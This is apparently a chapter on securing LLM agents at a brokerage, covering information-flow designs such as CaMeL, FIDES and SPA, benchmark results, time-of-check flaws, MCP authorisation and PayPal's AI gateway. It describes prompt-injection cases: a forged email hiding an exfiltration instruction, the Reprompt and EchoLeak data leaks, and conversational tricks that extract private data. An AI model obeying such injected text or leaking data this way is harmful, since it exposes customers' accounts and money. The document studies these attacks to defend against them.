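*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines Bell and LaPadula's rule with Biba's. Each source and destination has a secrecy level C and a trust level I. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if d is cleared for the secrecy level of s (C(s) ≤ C(d)) and s is at least as trusted as d (I(s) ≥ I(d)).

None of this requires the software to detect an injection. An email containing a skilful attack has the same label as one containing an honest question, so the software treats both the same way.

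### One request under four designs

Suppose an employee who answers the brokerage's inbox tells the assistant, "Reply to this customer and sell 100 shares if the email asks for it." A thief wrote the email in the customer's name. It contains a request to sell the shares and a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the customer's latest statement to an outside address.

The brokerage has two safeguards against this. Its order system rejects any order that the customer hasn't confirmed on screen, and email sessions have no access to account data. For comparison, suppose it had neither.

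With no separation, one model reads the request and the email together and has all the tools. It may write a reply, sell the shares and send the thief the statement. Whether it does so depends on its training, because no software blocks these actions.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a split between two models, similar to the brokerage's two sessions for quarterly reports. A privileged model has the tools but receives only the employee's request. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. It fetches the email, stores it as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.

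The privileged model has the quarantined model check whether the email requests a sale of 100 shares. The controller passes the answer to the privileged model only if it is exactly "yes" or "no". The quarantined model also drafts the reply, which the controller stores and sends without showing it to the privileged model.

The hidden instruction fails because the model that reads it can't send anything. But the forged sale goes ahead, since "yes" is the correct answer to the question. Willison's 2025 article describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. If the quarantined model also extracts the address for the reply, the attacker can supply a different one. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted and sends the result to the wrong person.

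**CaMeL.** The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads the email. For the employee's request, it might write:

```
email = get_email()
wants_sale = ask_quarantined("Sale of 100 shares?", email)
if wants_sale:
    sell_shares(100)
reply = ask_quarantined("Draft a reply", email)
send_email(to=address_on_file, body=reply)
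```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If the rule for orders requires trusted data, the interpreter refuses the sale or asks the employee to approve it, because the value `wants_sale` came from the email. The reply can go out because its address comes from the brokerage's own records. The hidden text can't add a line that sends the statement, because the program was complete before the email was opened. Willison also points out that this helps privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never sees the email.

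**FIDES**, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When the email arrives, the software hides the body in a variable because reading it would taint the planner's context. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model and read only that. It can also open the email, but the software then blocks any order.

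The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it can only be yes or no. A strict rule still blocks the thief's sale, but a looser one allows it on the grounds that a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction.

| Design | Who reads the email | Statement to the thief | Forged sale | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | The model with the tools | May go out | May go ahead | Sent |
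| Two models | Quarantined model | Blocked | Goes ahead | Sent, perhaps to an address from the email |
| CaMeL | Quarantined model | Blocked | Refused, or needs approval | Sent to the address on file |
| FIDES | Quarantined model, or the planner if it opens the email | Blocked | Refused under a strict rule | Sent to the address on file |

CaMeL and FIDES would treat the email the same way whether the real customer or someone else wrote it, because their labels record who could have written the text, and anyone could have written this email. Asking for the employee's approval doesn't help much either, because the employee can't tell whether the email is genuine. It works better to follow the brokerage's existing rule and have the assistant reply by asking the customer to log in and place the order there.

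### What the rules cost

These designs block legitimate requests as well as attacks, so a result is informative only if it includes both task completion and attack success. The table gives results for AgentDojo's banking tasks, the closest to the brokerage's work. The suite pairs 16 tasks with nine attacks each. Costa and colleagues ran the first four systems with GPT-4o, an older model. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the others, including their own agent, Randori, with GPT-5.2.

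| System | Rules enforced | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | No | 98.8% | 48 |
| One model with labels | Yes | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 65.0% | 7 |
| FIDES | Yes | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL | No | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL | Yes | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | Yes | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error in Garby and colleagues' runs are roughly plus or minus 20 to 25 percentage points, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without rules is weak evidence of a real difference. The CaMeL paper appeared as a preprint in spring 2025 and in a conference version in 2026, so anyone quoting a percentage from it should give the version and say whether the rules were on.

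CaMeL stopped nearly every attack even without its rules. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a user task with an attack, the attack needs a tool that a program for the user's task would never call, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop it. In one exception, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools the program called.

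Enforcing the rules reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. Banking is a hard case because in 44% of the suite's tasks the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% in the office suite. This difference may partly explain why *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks across AgentDojo as comparatively modest. The paper also predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. FIDES has already shown this effect, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

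*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related design, DRIFT, with several newer models and automatically generated attacks. Attack success rates were mostly in the low single digits, while against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35% of the generated attacks and 50% of the benchmark's own attacks succeeded. Task completion ranged from about a quarter to two-thirds, depending on the model.

FIDES completed some tasks by luck. When asked to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, it sometimes relied on the amount alone and never opened the untrusted description, which the benchmark counted as a success.

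Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons are unfair to these designs. In them, the protected agent fails a task whenever the software blocks an action, while the unprotected agent may do anything without asking. Real products usually make the unprotected agent ask a person first. A fairer test would count how many approvals each agent needs. An agent that finishes six of ten tasks alone and three more after one approval each would score 60% with no approvals allowed and 90% with one allowed per task.

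By this measure, basic label checks reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by up to a third without reducing task completion. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, also gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them, and it needed up to about half as many approvals. The test ran without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every blocked step in a successful task, so it measures how often the agent interrupts people but not how well they decide.

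### Keeping the label on stored data

A label can also get lost between requests. Suppose a forged email on Monday gives new bank details for a customer, and the assistant saves them in its notes. On Tuesday, an employee asks the assistant to update the customer's record with "the details from yesterday". If the note has lost its label, the thief's account number looks like the brokerage's own data.

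SPA stores the content, label and a short description of each result separately. The planner receives only the description, such as "bank details from an email", which is enough to include the details in a plan. If the plan uses them to update a payment record, the software restores the untrusted label when it retrieves the details, and the rule for payment records blocks the update.

SPA's planner writes one complete plan for each request, and software checks the entire plan before running any of it. If the plan breaks a rule, the request fails. The planner can't retry, because it could then adjust an unsafe plan a little each time until it passed.

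Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, enforcing the rules reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero and task completion from 53% to 29%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The attacks rarely succeeded even without the rules, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks seldom target stored data. The experiment therefore supports keeping labels on stored data less strongly than the reasoning does.

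### Leaks in an ordinary conversation

People can also talk an assistant into revealing private data without injecting instructions. Shim and colleagues tested a defence that told the model to check identity and seek consent whenever someone requested private information. They got around it with conversations that the model didn't recognise as requests. In one, the attacker opens a shared document and invites the assistant to fill in its section. In another, the attacker lists true and false facts about a person and asks the assistant to clean up the list. The true facts are the ones it refuses to delete. A third attack makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another. These attacks obtained 44% to 76% of the private items, compared with 2% to 3% for the attacks the defence was built to stop.

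Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share data, however the model interprets the action. Each record has a label naming its owner, based on where the record came from. Software outside the model works out who can read the destination and blocks the write if the owner hasn't agreed to share the record with them. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up trick caused no leaks with FlowSeal, compared with a leak rate of 34.7% with another defence.

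FlowSeal still depends on a model for one task, detecting paraphrases that reveal a record without repeating any of its words. This separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. It doesn't receive the conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it can still miss a paraphrase. FlowSeal also isn't designed to stop prompt injection. At the brokerage, it would be most useful for the employees' version of the assistant, which can write to documents that many people read.

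### Rules inside the database

A single database query can mix data from thousands of customers, and a label on the whole database wouldn't show what went into the result. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes data flow control, in which the database enforces rules about which rows may contribute to an answer. The prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites each query to include the check, so the rule applies to any query the model writes.

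One rule guards against injection by having the database drop any result that draws on an unsanitised row. Each row has a "sanitised" field, which starts as false when a user or an agent writes the row. At the brokerage, this would keep a stranger's payment reference out of the context window. Another rule drops statistics based on fewer than three people. An employee may be allowed to see average holdings by village, but in a village with one customer, the average is that customer's holdings. Ordinary access control misses this because it checks which tables the employee may use, not how many people each statistic covers.

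In early tests, the check added almost no time to most queries, and it added at least ten times less than methods that record the full origin of every result. The tests used a single simple rule and part of a standard benchmark. The "sanitised" field is only as reliable as the procedure that sets it, and no procedure can guarantee that a piece of text won't influence a model. The brokerage could mark text as sanitised only after an employee has read it.

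### What a branch gives away

Labels on data can fail to track information that the agent's choices reveal. For example, if an agent opens one of two links depending on a customer's balance, the link it opens reveals something about that balance.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, guarantees only that secret data won't flow directly to someone who shouldn't have it. It deliberately doesn't track indirect leaks, in which an agent's visible choices reveal something about a secret. To prevent those as well, the software would have to block almost every tool with visible effects once the agent had read a secret. A brokerage using FIDES would therefore have to limit how many of these revealing choices an outsider can see.

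CaMeL tries to track branches, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. In one, a program sets a flag called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so it stays public and CaMeL lets the program send an email that depends on it. SPA avoids this problem by checking both branches before it runs either. CaMeL also doesn't track labels in the code that retries failed programs. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether each attempt was blocked, and repeat this until they have the whole secret.

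Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to see, so Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that it guarantees noninterference. This means that if two runs differ only in their secrets, every public result is equally likely in both. The guarantee holds for every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running, but it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model. The developer still has to label the data correctly and put checks on the right tools.

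### Exceptions

A proof can't protect a firm from exceptions that the firm itself makes. Randori, which runs on LLMbda, lets a plan endorse untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted. The planner decides what to endorse before it sees any outside data, and the proof shows that an endorsement can't release secrets. Endorsement makes the agent more useful. When Garby and colleagues removed it, task completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

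Endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 attempts. The task was to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the software blocked the payment. Garby and colleagues note that several independent designs have trouble with this kind of task, and they regard this as a limit of the whole approach. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, labels can't show whether those instructions are correct.

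Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse data to reduce the number of approvals. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement also covers any hidden text in the email that the user didn't see, whereas separate approvals are tedious but cover only one action each. They chose not to offer a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

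FIDES makes an exception for yes-or-no answers. A single bit can't contain an instruction, but it can trigger any action the plan has prepared, whether that is selling 100 shares or 100,000. The brokerage should therefore base exceptions on the worst action they could trigger, regardless of the size of the answer. Garby and colleagues add that a log can't show whether a particular exception let through a harmless value or a real leak.

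### When the content is false

Rules that restrict actions can't protect an answer that triggers no action. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The plan runs correctly and the software blocks nothing, but the user gets a useless summary. They suggest a stricter rule could also require a message's content to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send anyone a summary of an outside email.

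The false dividend report would get through in the same way, although labels can help a little. Because the label stays with the text, the software that displays the answer can add the publisher's name and a warning without relying on the model to include them.

### Writing the rules

Someone has to write a rule for every tool and keep the rules up to date. The CaMeL researchers list this among their system's main limitations, along with approval fatigue. Girrens and Wang point out that a wrong rule can block safe work or allow unsafe actions. Neelou and colleagues object that such designs add delay and force developers to restructure their applications.

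Defenders reply that a few general rules can cover a lot. Costa and colleagues used three for all of AgentDojo, and Kolluri and colleagues think two are enough for most practical cases. *APPA* (2026) makes it possible to add labels gradually. If a tool has no label yet, the software records its output as unresolved, and a check passes only if it would still pass once someone supplies the label. A brokerage also has an easier job than the maker of a general assistant, because its assistant has only a few tools and tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a group of researchers who advise restricting agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks.

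Developers can now get these designs in Microsoft software. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. FIDES runs as middleware, a layer between the agent and its tools, which partly addresses the complaint about restructuring. According to Microsoft's documentation, it gives each item an integrity label of trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label of public, private or tied to a user's identity. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that also cover GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and the Model Context Protocol.

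This shows that firms can use the design, but not how many do. Microsoft's announcement says that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or an allow-list written by hand. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which actions its software blocks when the context is untrusted, and ask to see it block one.

### The outer boundary

A sandbox and a limit on outgoing traffic still apply even if labels are wrong or the software that checks them has bugs. SPA can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, read-only files, few privileges and a time limit. A compromised tool then can't contact anyone directly, though it can still return false data.

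Tools that need the network should have an allow-list of addresses, like the one the brokerage uses for links. The brokerage's account lookup should connect only to the account database, and its news search only to the search provider. The list should name exact services, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through a relay on a domain that Microsoft had approved.

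## Handling data streams and API calls safely

An allow-list of addresses controls where the assistant's tools may connect. The brokerage has to check separately whether the data returned is still accurate when somebody acts on it and whether a call is safe to make twice, because its price feed runs continuously and its orders move customers' money.

### What changes when data never stops arriving

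The brokerage can scan its whole document collection before anyone searches it, but software has to check each message in a price feed as it arrives, comparing it only with earlier ones. This means it can miss a gradual change. The rule that quarantines a price more than 20% away from the previous one would pass four successive rises of 19%, which together double the price. A second rule that compares each price with the one from ten minutes earlier would catch this.

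The checks also have to keep up with the feed. Suppose the feed delivers 1,000 messages a second and the checks can handle 900. A queue forms, and after two and a quarter minutes each new message waits 15 seconds. The brokerage's price gateway must withhold prices that old, so even genuine prices are useless by the time they are checked. A gateway that falls behind can skip to the newest price for each share, but it can't skip reports of completed trades, because each one changes what a customer owns.

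Messages may also arrive late, twice or out of order. A late price can overwrite a newer one, and a trade report that arrives twice can make a customer who bought 200 shares appear to own 400.

### From the feed to the context window

The price gateway takes each message through six steps:

1. It authenticates the connection, using the vendor's certificate and key, before it reads any prices. It does this again after every reconnection.
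2. It checks the format and range, using the validation rules the brokerage wrote when it approved the feed.
3. It checks the timestamp and sequence number. The vendor numbers the messages for each share, so a repeated number means a duplicate, which the gateway drops. A jump from 5,001 to 5,003 means a missing message, and the gateway requests it again. The gateway also rejects any timestamp more than a second in the future, because that price would seem fresh for too long.
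4. It sets an expiry time, here 15 seconds.
5. It attaches a label with the source, trust level, permitted use and expiry time.
6. It admits the message or puts it in quarantine.

Shares in a small company may not trade for an hour, so an hour-old price can still be correct. The brokerage's gateway should therefore measure the 15-second age limit from the last price or heartbeat, a regular signal that many feeds send to show that the connection is working and nothing has changed. If the feed stalls at 10:14, every price expires 15 seconds later, and the assistant can't quote the 10:14 price at 11:00.

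The gateway can't remove a price once it has entered the context window. If a customer asks for a price at 10:00 and then asks at 10:20 whether it's above what they paid, the model may use the old price because it is still in the conversation. The software that assembles the context window before each answer can replace expired prices with a note that they have expired, and fetch new ones.

### A price that changes before the order

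At 10:30:00 a customer asks the assistant to sell 200 shares, and the current price is 412p. The assistant prepares the order, and the customer reads the confirmation screen. By the time they confirm at 10:30:50, the price is 396p, so the order goes out based on a price that has gone stale since the assistant read it.

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when software checks a fact and then acts on it after it has changed. The flaw is decades old, but language models lengthen the delay between the check and the action because they take seconds to plan, and people take even longer to confirm.

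The brokerage fixes this in three ways. The order carries a price limit, such as 405p or better, and the exchange won't trade below it. When the order system sends the order, it rechecks that the customer owns the shares and that the account isn't frozen. Each order also has a one-time request number, so a repeated message can't sell another 200 shares.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of this flaw in language-model agents. They took 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 of them could go wrong if something changed between calls. They tried three repairs with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of calls detected 14% of the vulnerable plans. The third repair merged the two tools into one, so that the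 model didn't have to run between the check and the action, and this cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Together, the three repairs reduced the share of runs containing the flaw from 12% to 8%, a difference of only two or three tasks.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate websites by reading pages and clicking. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In another, it had to buy a share only if the price was rising, and the price dropped before the agent clicked. All ten agents failed both tasks.

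Adding a warning about page changes to the system prompt made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues had more success with software that recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the click if it found any. They added it to one of the agents and ran 14 cases ten times each without a failure. The gap shrank from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. But a harmless change, such as a new advert, can also cancel the click. The software also checks only what the page shows, so it would miss a price that had changed on the seller's server but not yet on the screen.

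### Checking at the moment of writing

A conditional write closes the gap between checking data and changing it, provided the facts being checked are in one database record. It is a single database command that makes a change only if stated conditions still hold. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a permission, while another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Without conditional writes, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, whether or not the data was checked first. The conditional write made no unsafe changes under the conditions it covered.

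Checking first let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes under ordinary timing, so it protects fairly well against unlucky timing but poorly against an attacker who can choose when to act.

A conditional write checks only the conditions it is given, so somebody still has to decide which ones matter. It missed all five hazards that nobody had written a condition for, such as an approval that had since expired. A cruder check, which refuses to write if the record has changed in any way, was just as safe in the main test but blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A conditional write also can't cover a fact held in another system. When a separate service granted permission and withdrew it just after the check, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe.

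The brokerage can store an account's freeze status and the number of shares available to sell in one record, and reserve shares with a conditional write that succeeds only if the account is not frozen and enough shares are available. The exchange holds the current price, so the order itself has to include the price condition, in the form of a price limit.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the model shouldn't supply the data used for these checks. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong version number for a record in 43.7% of its proposals. For that model, 14.7% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the check relied on the model's number, and none did when the software kept the number itself. So the brokerage's software should keep timestamps and request numbers itself rather than pass them through the model.

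A refusal should also include the reason. Models that saw an outdated copy of a record and were told only that it had changed retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When the message named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried after 1.6%. These were small open models, so the figures may not apply to leading ones, but returning "the price is 396p and the limit is 405p" would take the brokerage almost no extra work.

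### When a call gets no answer

Suppose the order system sends an order and gets no response for five seconds. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the call failed before it had any effect, it is still running, or it succeeded but the result isn't visible yet. These may look the same to the order system, but resending the order completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

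The one-time request number, which engineers call an idempotency key, makes the retry safe. The sender puts the same number on every attempt, and the receiver carries out at most one request with that number. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the number as a hash of the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time period. However, two attempts on either side of the boundary between periods get different numbers and could both be carried out, while a customer who wants to sell 200 shares twice within one period may sell them only once. The brokerage's order system can instead create a random number each time it displays a confirmation screen, so that each confirmation can produce only one order.

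If a service doesn't accept request numbers, the sender can look up whether the first attempt worked before trying again. However, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that a lookup that omitted requests in progress was worse than no lookup, because agents relied on it instead of asking a person. The paper also warns about automatic retries in the software beneath the model. If that software resends an order without a request number, every lost acknowledgement creates a duplicate that isn't reported to the model. When a service doesn't accept request numbers, the brokerage should therefore turn off automatic retries, tell the customer that the order's status is unknown, and have an employee call the other firm.

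### Rules for outgoing calls

Each service the assistant calls should require its own narrow, short-lived credential and check it on every call, as the account service already does with its ten-minute tokens. An attacker who steals a key from the news search then can't use it to read an account.

The arguments in an API call need a strict format. The order tool might accept a share code from a fixed list, a whole number from 1 to 10,000 and a price limit, and refuse a call that contains anything else. Software shouldn't try to repair an invalid call by guessing the intended values. A strict format leaves no comment field in which to hide stolen data, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken order for 2,000 shares instead of 200, so the customer has to catch that error on the confirmation screen.

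Rate limits should apply to each customer across all sessions, because a per-session limit resets with each new chat. Spending limits have a time-of-check flaw if the software checks the budget before a call but records the cost afterwards, because it checks ten expensive calls that start together against the same unspent budget. The software should reserve the highest possible cost before each call and release what the call didn't use.

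The address a domain points to can also change after software checks it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a domain that points to a harmless machine during the check and to a machine inside the firm's own network when the software connects. The software can prevent this by saving the address from the first lookup and connecting to that address.

Everything that comes back from a data stream or API call is untrusted until software has checked its format and size and labelled it. This includes error messages, which are easy to overlook. A developer may validate successful replies carefully but paste error text straight into the context window so that the model can correct its call. Whoever runs the web server writes that text, so it needs the same checks as any other reply. The brokerage can replace each outside error with a message from its own short list, such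 as "not found" or "try again later".

### Reprompt

A flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal shows why a check has to run on every call. The security firm Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Varonis' *Reprompt* explains that a web link could fill in Copilot's prompt through the q parameter in its address. When someone clicked the link, Copilot ran the text as if the user had typed it, with access to that user's data and conversation memory. Copilot had a safeguard against leaks, but Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability as Hackers Eye to Exploit With New “Reprompt” Attack* says it applied only to the first request. When the injected text made Copilot repeat an action, a later attempt sent the data out. An outside server then supplied further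 instructions based on Copilot's earlier replies, so inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker was taking. SecurityWeek reports that the theft could continue after the user closed Copilot.

The leak check had to run on every call. Checking the user's identity each time would not have helped, because the session did belong to the user. The brokerage can require this by having its software log every outgoing call and every leak check, with a daily report that must show no unchecked calls. It should also treat text from a link as untrusted. A link may fill in the question box, but the customer should have to press "send".

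Varonis reported in June 2026 that it had found a similar attack, SearchLeak, in Copilot's enterprise search, where the assistant can access whatever the employee can.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many tools that a brokerage might buy use the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's developer kits get more than 400 million downloads a month and that the latest version of the protocol came out on 28 July. In the protocol, the client is the part of the assistant that makes requests, and the server is the program that offers a tool.

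Authorisation is optional in the protocol, so a vendor's claim to support it tells a buyer nothing about access control. The brokerage should make authorisation a condition of purchase. For servers that support it over the web, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets these rules:

- The client sends an access token with every request. The token goes in a header and never in the query part of a web address, where logs might record it.
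- The client names the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another API. It has to get a separate one.
- If a login response names the authorisation server that sent it, the client must check that this is the one it contacted. Otherwise a malicious authorisation server could trick the client into handing over a code or token that an honest one had issued.

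Passing a token on to a second API is risky because that API might accept it without anyone having checked whom it was meant for, and the API's logs could show the wrong caller. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) only recommends short token lifetimes, so the brokerage has to set its own limit.

The protocol advises clients to request few permissions at first and ask for more when a server refuses a call. Each time a client asks for more, it keeps the permissions it requested before, so by the end of a long conversation its token may cover everything the customer has done that day. This is one reason a token should not replace the customer's confirmation of an order.

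The July version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request has to contain everything the server needs. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the change, gives the example of a shopping basket. The server creates an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back with later calls, which the announcement says is often more powerful than a hidden session. However, a model could get the identifier wrong, as Phi-4-mini did with version numbers, or injected text could supply somebody else's. The protocol's security guidance therefore forbids servers from accepting an identifier as proof of identity, and advises them to tie it to the user named in the verified token.

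Other changes make calls easier to check. Requests now name the operation in a header, so a gateway can apply rate limits without opening the message, and servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. Argument formats can now contain conditions, such as requiring a price limit for certain orders. Lists of available tools have an expiry time, but a tool that the brokerage withdraws can stay on a client's list until the list expires, so the server has to refuse calls to that tool.

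Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of the authorisation changes is fundamentally new. They apply practices that firms already use for other software, so a brokerage with a working identity system can build on it. The servers vary in quality. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning, in which a tool's description or data misleads the model, in 5.5%. Before connecting a server, the brokerage can test whether it rejects a token issued for a different service.

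### Screening a reply while it streams

When an assistant displays a reply piece by piece, a check on the finished reply comes too late, so the software has to hold back some of the text until it has been checked.

For a fixed pattern, the software never has to hold back more than L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest string it looks for. A match that starts at a given character ends at most L − 1 characters later, so by then the software knows whether that character begins a match and can release it if not. A 16-digit card number with three spaces has 19 characters, so the software holds back 18. If the model writes 240 characters a second, the delay is 18 ÷ 240 = 0.075 seconds, which a reader won't notice.

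The software has to keep those 18 characters when the next piece of the reply arrives, because a card number can be split across two pieces. The calculation fails if the model spells out the digits in words or splits the number between two replies. Keeping card numbers out of the context window is still safer.

No fixed length of text is always enough to determine what a passage means. "You should sell everything today" may be advice that a brokerage isn't licensed to give, but if the next sentence attributes the advice to a blogger and explains why most analysts disagree, the passage is a news summary. A check on meaning must therefore either wait for the later words or predict them.

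Such predictions can be fairly accurate. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a monitor on 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies with labels on individual tokens. The monitor scored above 95%, comparable with detectors that read the whole reply, after seeing 18% of the tokens on average. In a reply of 1,200 characters, that is about 216 characters, or 0.9 seconds at the same speed. The delay is twelve times as long as for a card number, and a customer watching the reply appear will already have read those characters unless the software holds them back.

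*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply are. It scored 81.9 on F1, which combines the share of harmful replies detected with the share of alarms that are correct, compared with 80.4 for an earlier detector of the same size. A much smaller version missed 3.5% of harmful content in one streaming test. Both works deal with generally harmful content, so the brokerage would have to test a monitor on its own cases, such as unlicensed advice. It could release each sentence of a reply only after the monitor has passed it. At 240 characters a second, a 120-character sentence takes half a second to generate. If the monitor detected a problem only during the next sentence, the earlier one would already have been released.

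### PayPal's gateway

A firm with many AI applications can put these checks in one gateway instead of building them into each application. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the gateway that PayPal runs between its own software and more than 100 models from several providers. It serves over 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day. They started from ten requirements:

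| Requirement | How the gateway meets it |
|---|---|
| One interface to approved models | A central register lists each model and where it runs |
| No provider keys in applications | Applications hold an internal credential; the gateway obtains the provider's |
| Rules that follow the person | Each request made for a person depends on their current place in the organisation |
| Changes through settings | A new model, price or budget needs no new code |
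| Fast streaming | The gateway translates replies piece by piece as they pass |
| Data protection | Where a use requires it, software looks for personal and payment data in prompts |
| Defined behaviour in failures | Access and data protection fail closed; monitoring fails open |
| Support for long connections | Voice calls of up to 30 minutes survive software updates |
| A record of every request | Each record names the caller and the cost |
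| Gradual introduction | PayPal moved one function at a time, and no team had to change its application |

Several of these requirements would be hard to fail as written. For example, the streaming requirement is that overhead be "small and stable under load", with no figure given. The requirement on failures is much better because an auditor can test it by switching off a component.

PayPal built the gateway in two parts. A separate service checks identity, permissions and budgets before a request goes out, which may require fetching information. A filter inside the gateway translates the reply as it streams and counts its tokens. By default, the reply doesn't wait for the separate service.

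Sasidharan and colleagues measured a median gateway overhead of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests had an overhead of 11 milliseconds or less. The test sent about 2,260 requests a second through two small instances of the gateway, and no requests failed. However, it used a simulated model and measured only the request path, which excludes the translation of replies. All the simulated users shared one credential, which made identity checks unusually quick. The results show that basic access checks can add little overhead, but the test did not measure the overhead of searching every prompt for personal data.

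The gateway searches prompts for sensitive values using fixed patterns and a detection model that PayPal runs itself. Depending on the application, it blocks the prompt, removes the values, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply. The detector can miss sensitive values, and Sasidharan and colleagues claim only that it reduces exposure.

### What should happen when a check breaks

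PayPal's choices are a good starting point for the brokerage, which differs on a few of them.

| What fails | PayPal's gateway | The brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| The service that checks requests | Rejects the request | The same |
| An access rule | Denies access | The same |
| The search for sensitive data | Doesn't send the prompt | The same |
| A spending rule | Denies the request, or only logs the error if the rule is on trial | The same |
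| Settings at start-up | Refuses to start | The same |
| An update to the rules | Keeps the last valid version | Keeps it for an hour, then refuses |
| The metrics service | Carries on | Carries on, but sends no order that it can't log |

Keeping the last valid rules when an update fails avoids an outage. But if the failed update was meant to withdraw someone's access, that person keeps it until another update succeeds. The brokerage's one-hour limit is a compromise between these two risks.

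PayPal can let requests through when monitoring fails, partly because the gateway keeps the lasting record of each request in its own access log, which doesn't depend on the metrics service. The gateway writes this record even when a client disconnects halfway through a request. PayPal moved the records there after an earlier design silently lost some. The brokerage relies on its logs to prove that customers confirmed their orders, so its order system should write the log entry before sending the order.

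Failing closed can hurt customers too. If the order system's checks break during a market crash, nobody can sell through the assistant. An attacker who can overload the checks can cause the same outage. The brokerage needs to give customers a separate way to trade, such as a phone line with employees. The assistant can also shut down only the affected functions, so it can still answer questions about fees when the price feed stops.

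### Voice calls

PayPal's gateway also carries more than 2,000 voice calls at once. It keeps a connection open for the whole call and forwards each piece of audio as it arrives, without storing it first. PayPal has updated the gateway more than ten times during live calls without dropping any, partly because an old copy of the software can keep running for up to an hour while its calls finish.

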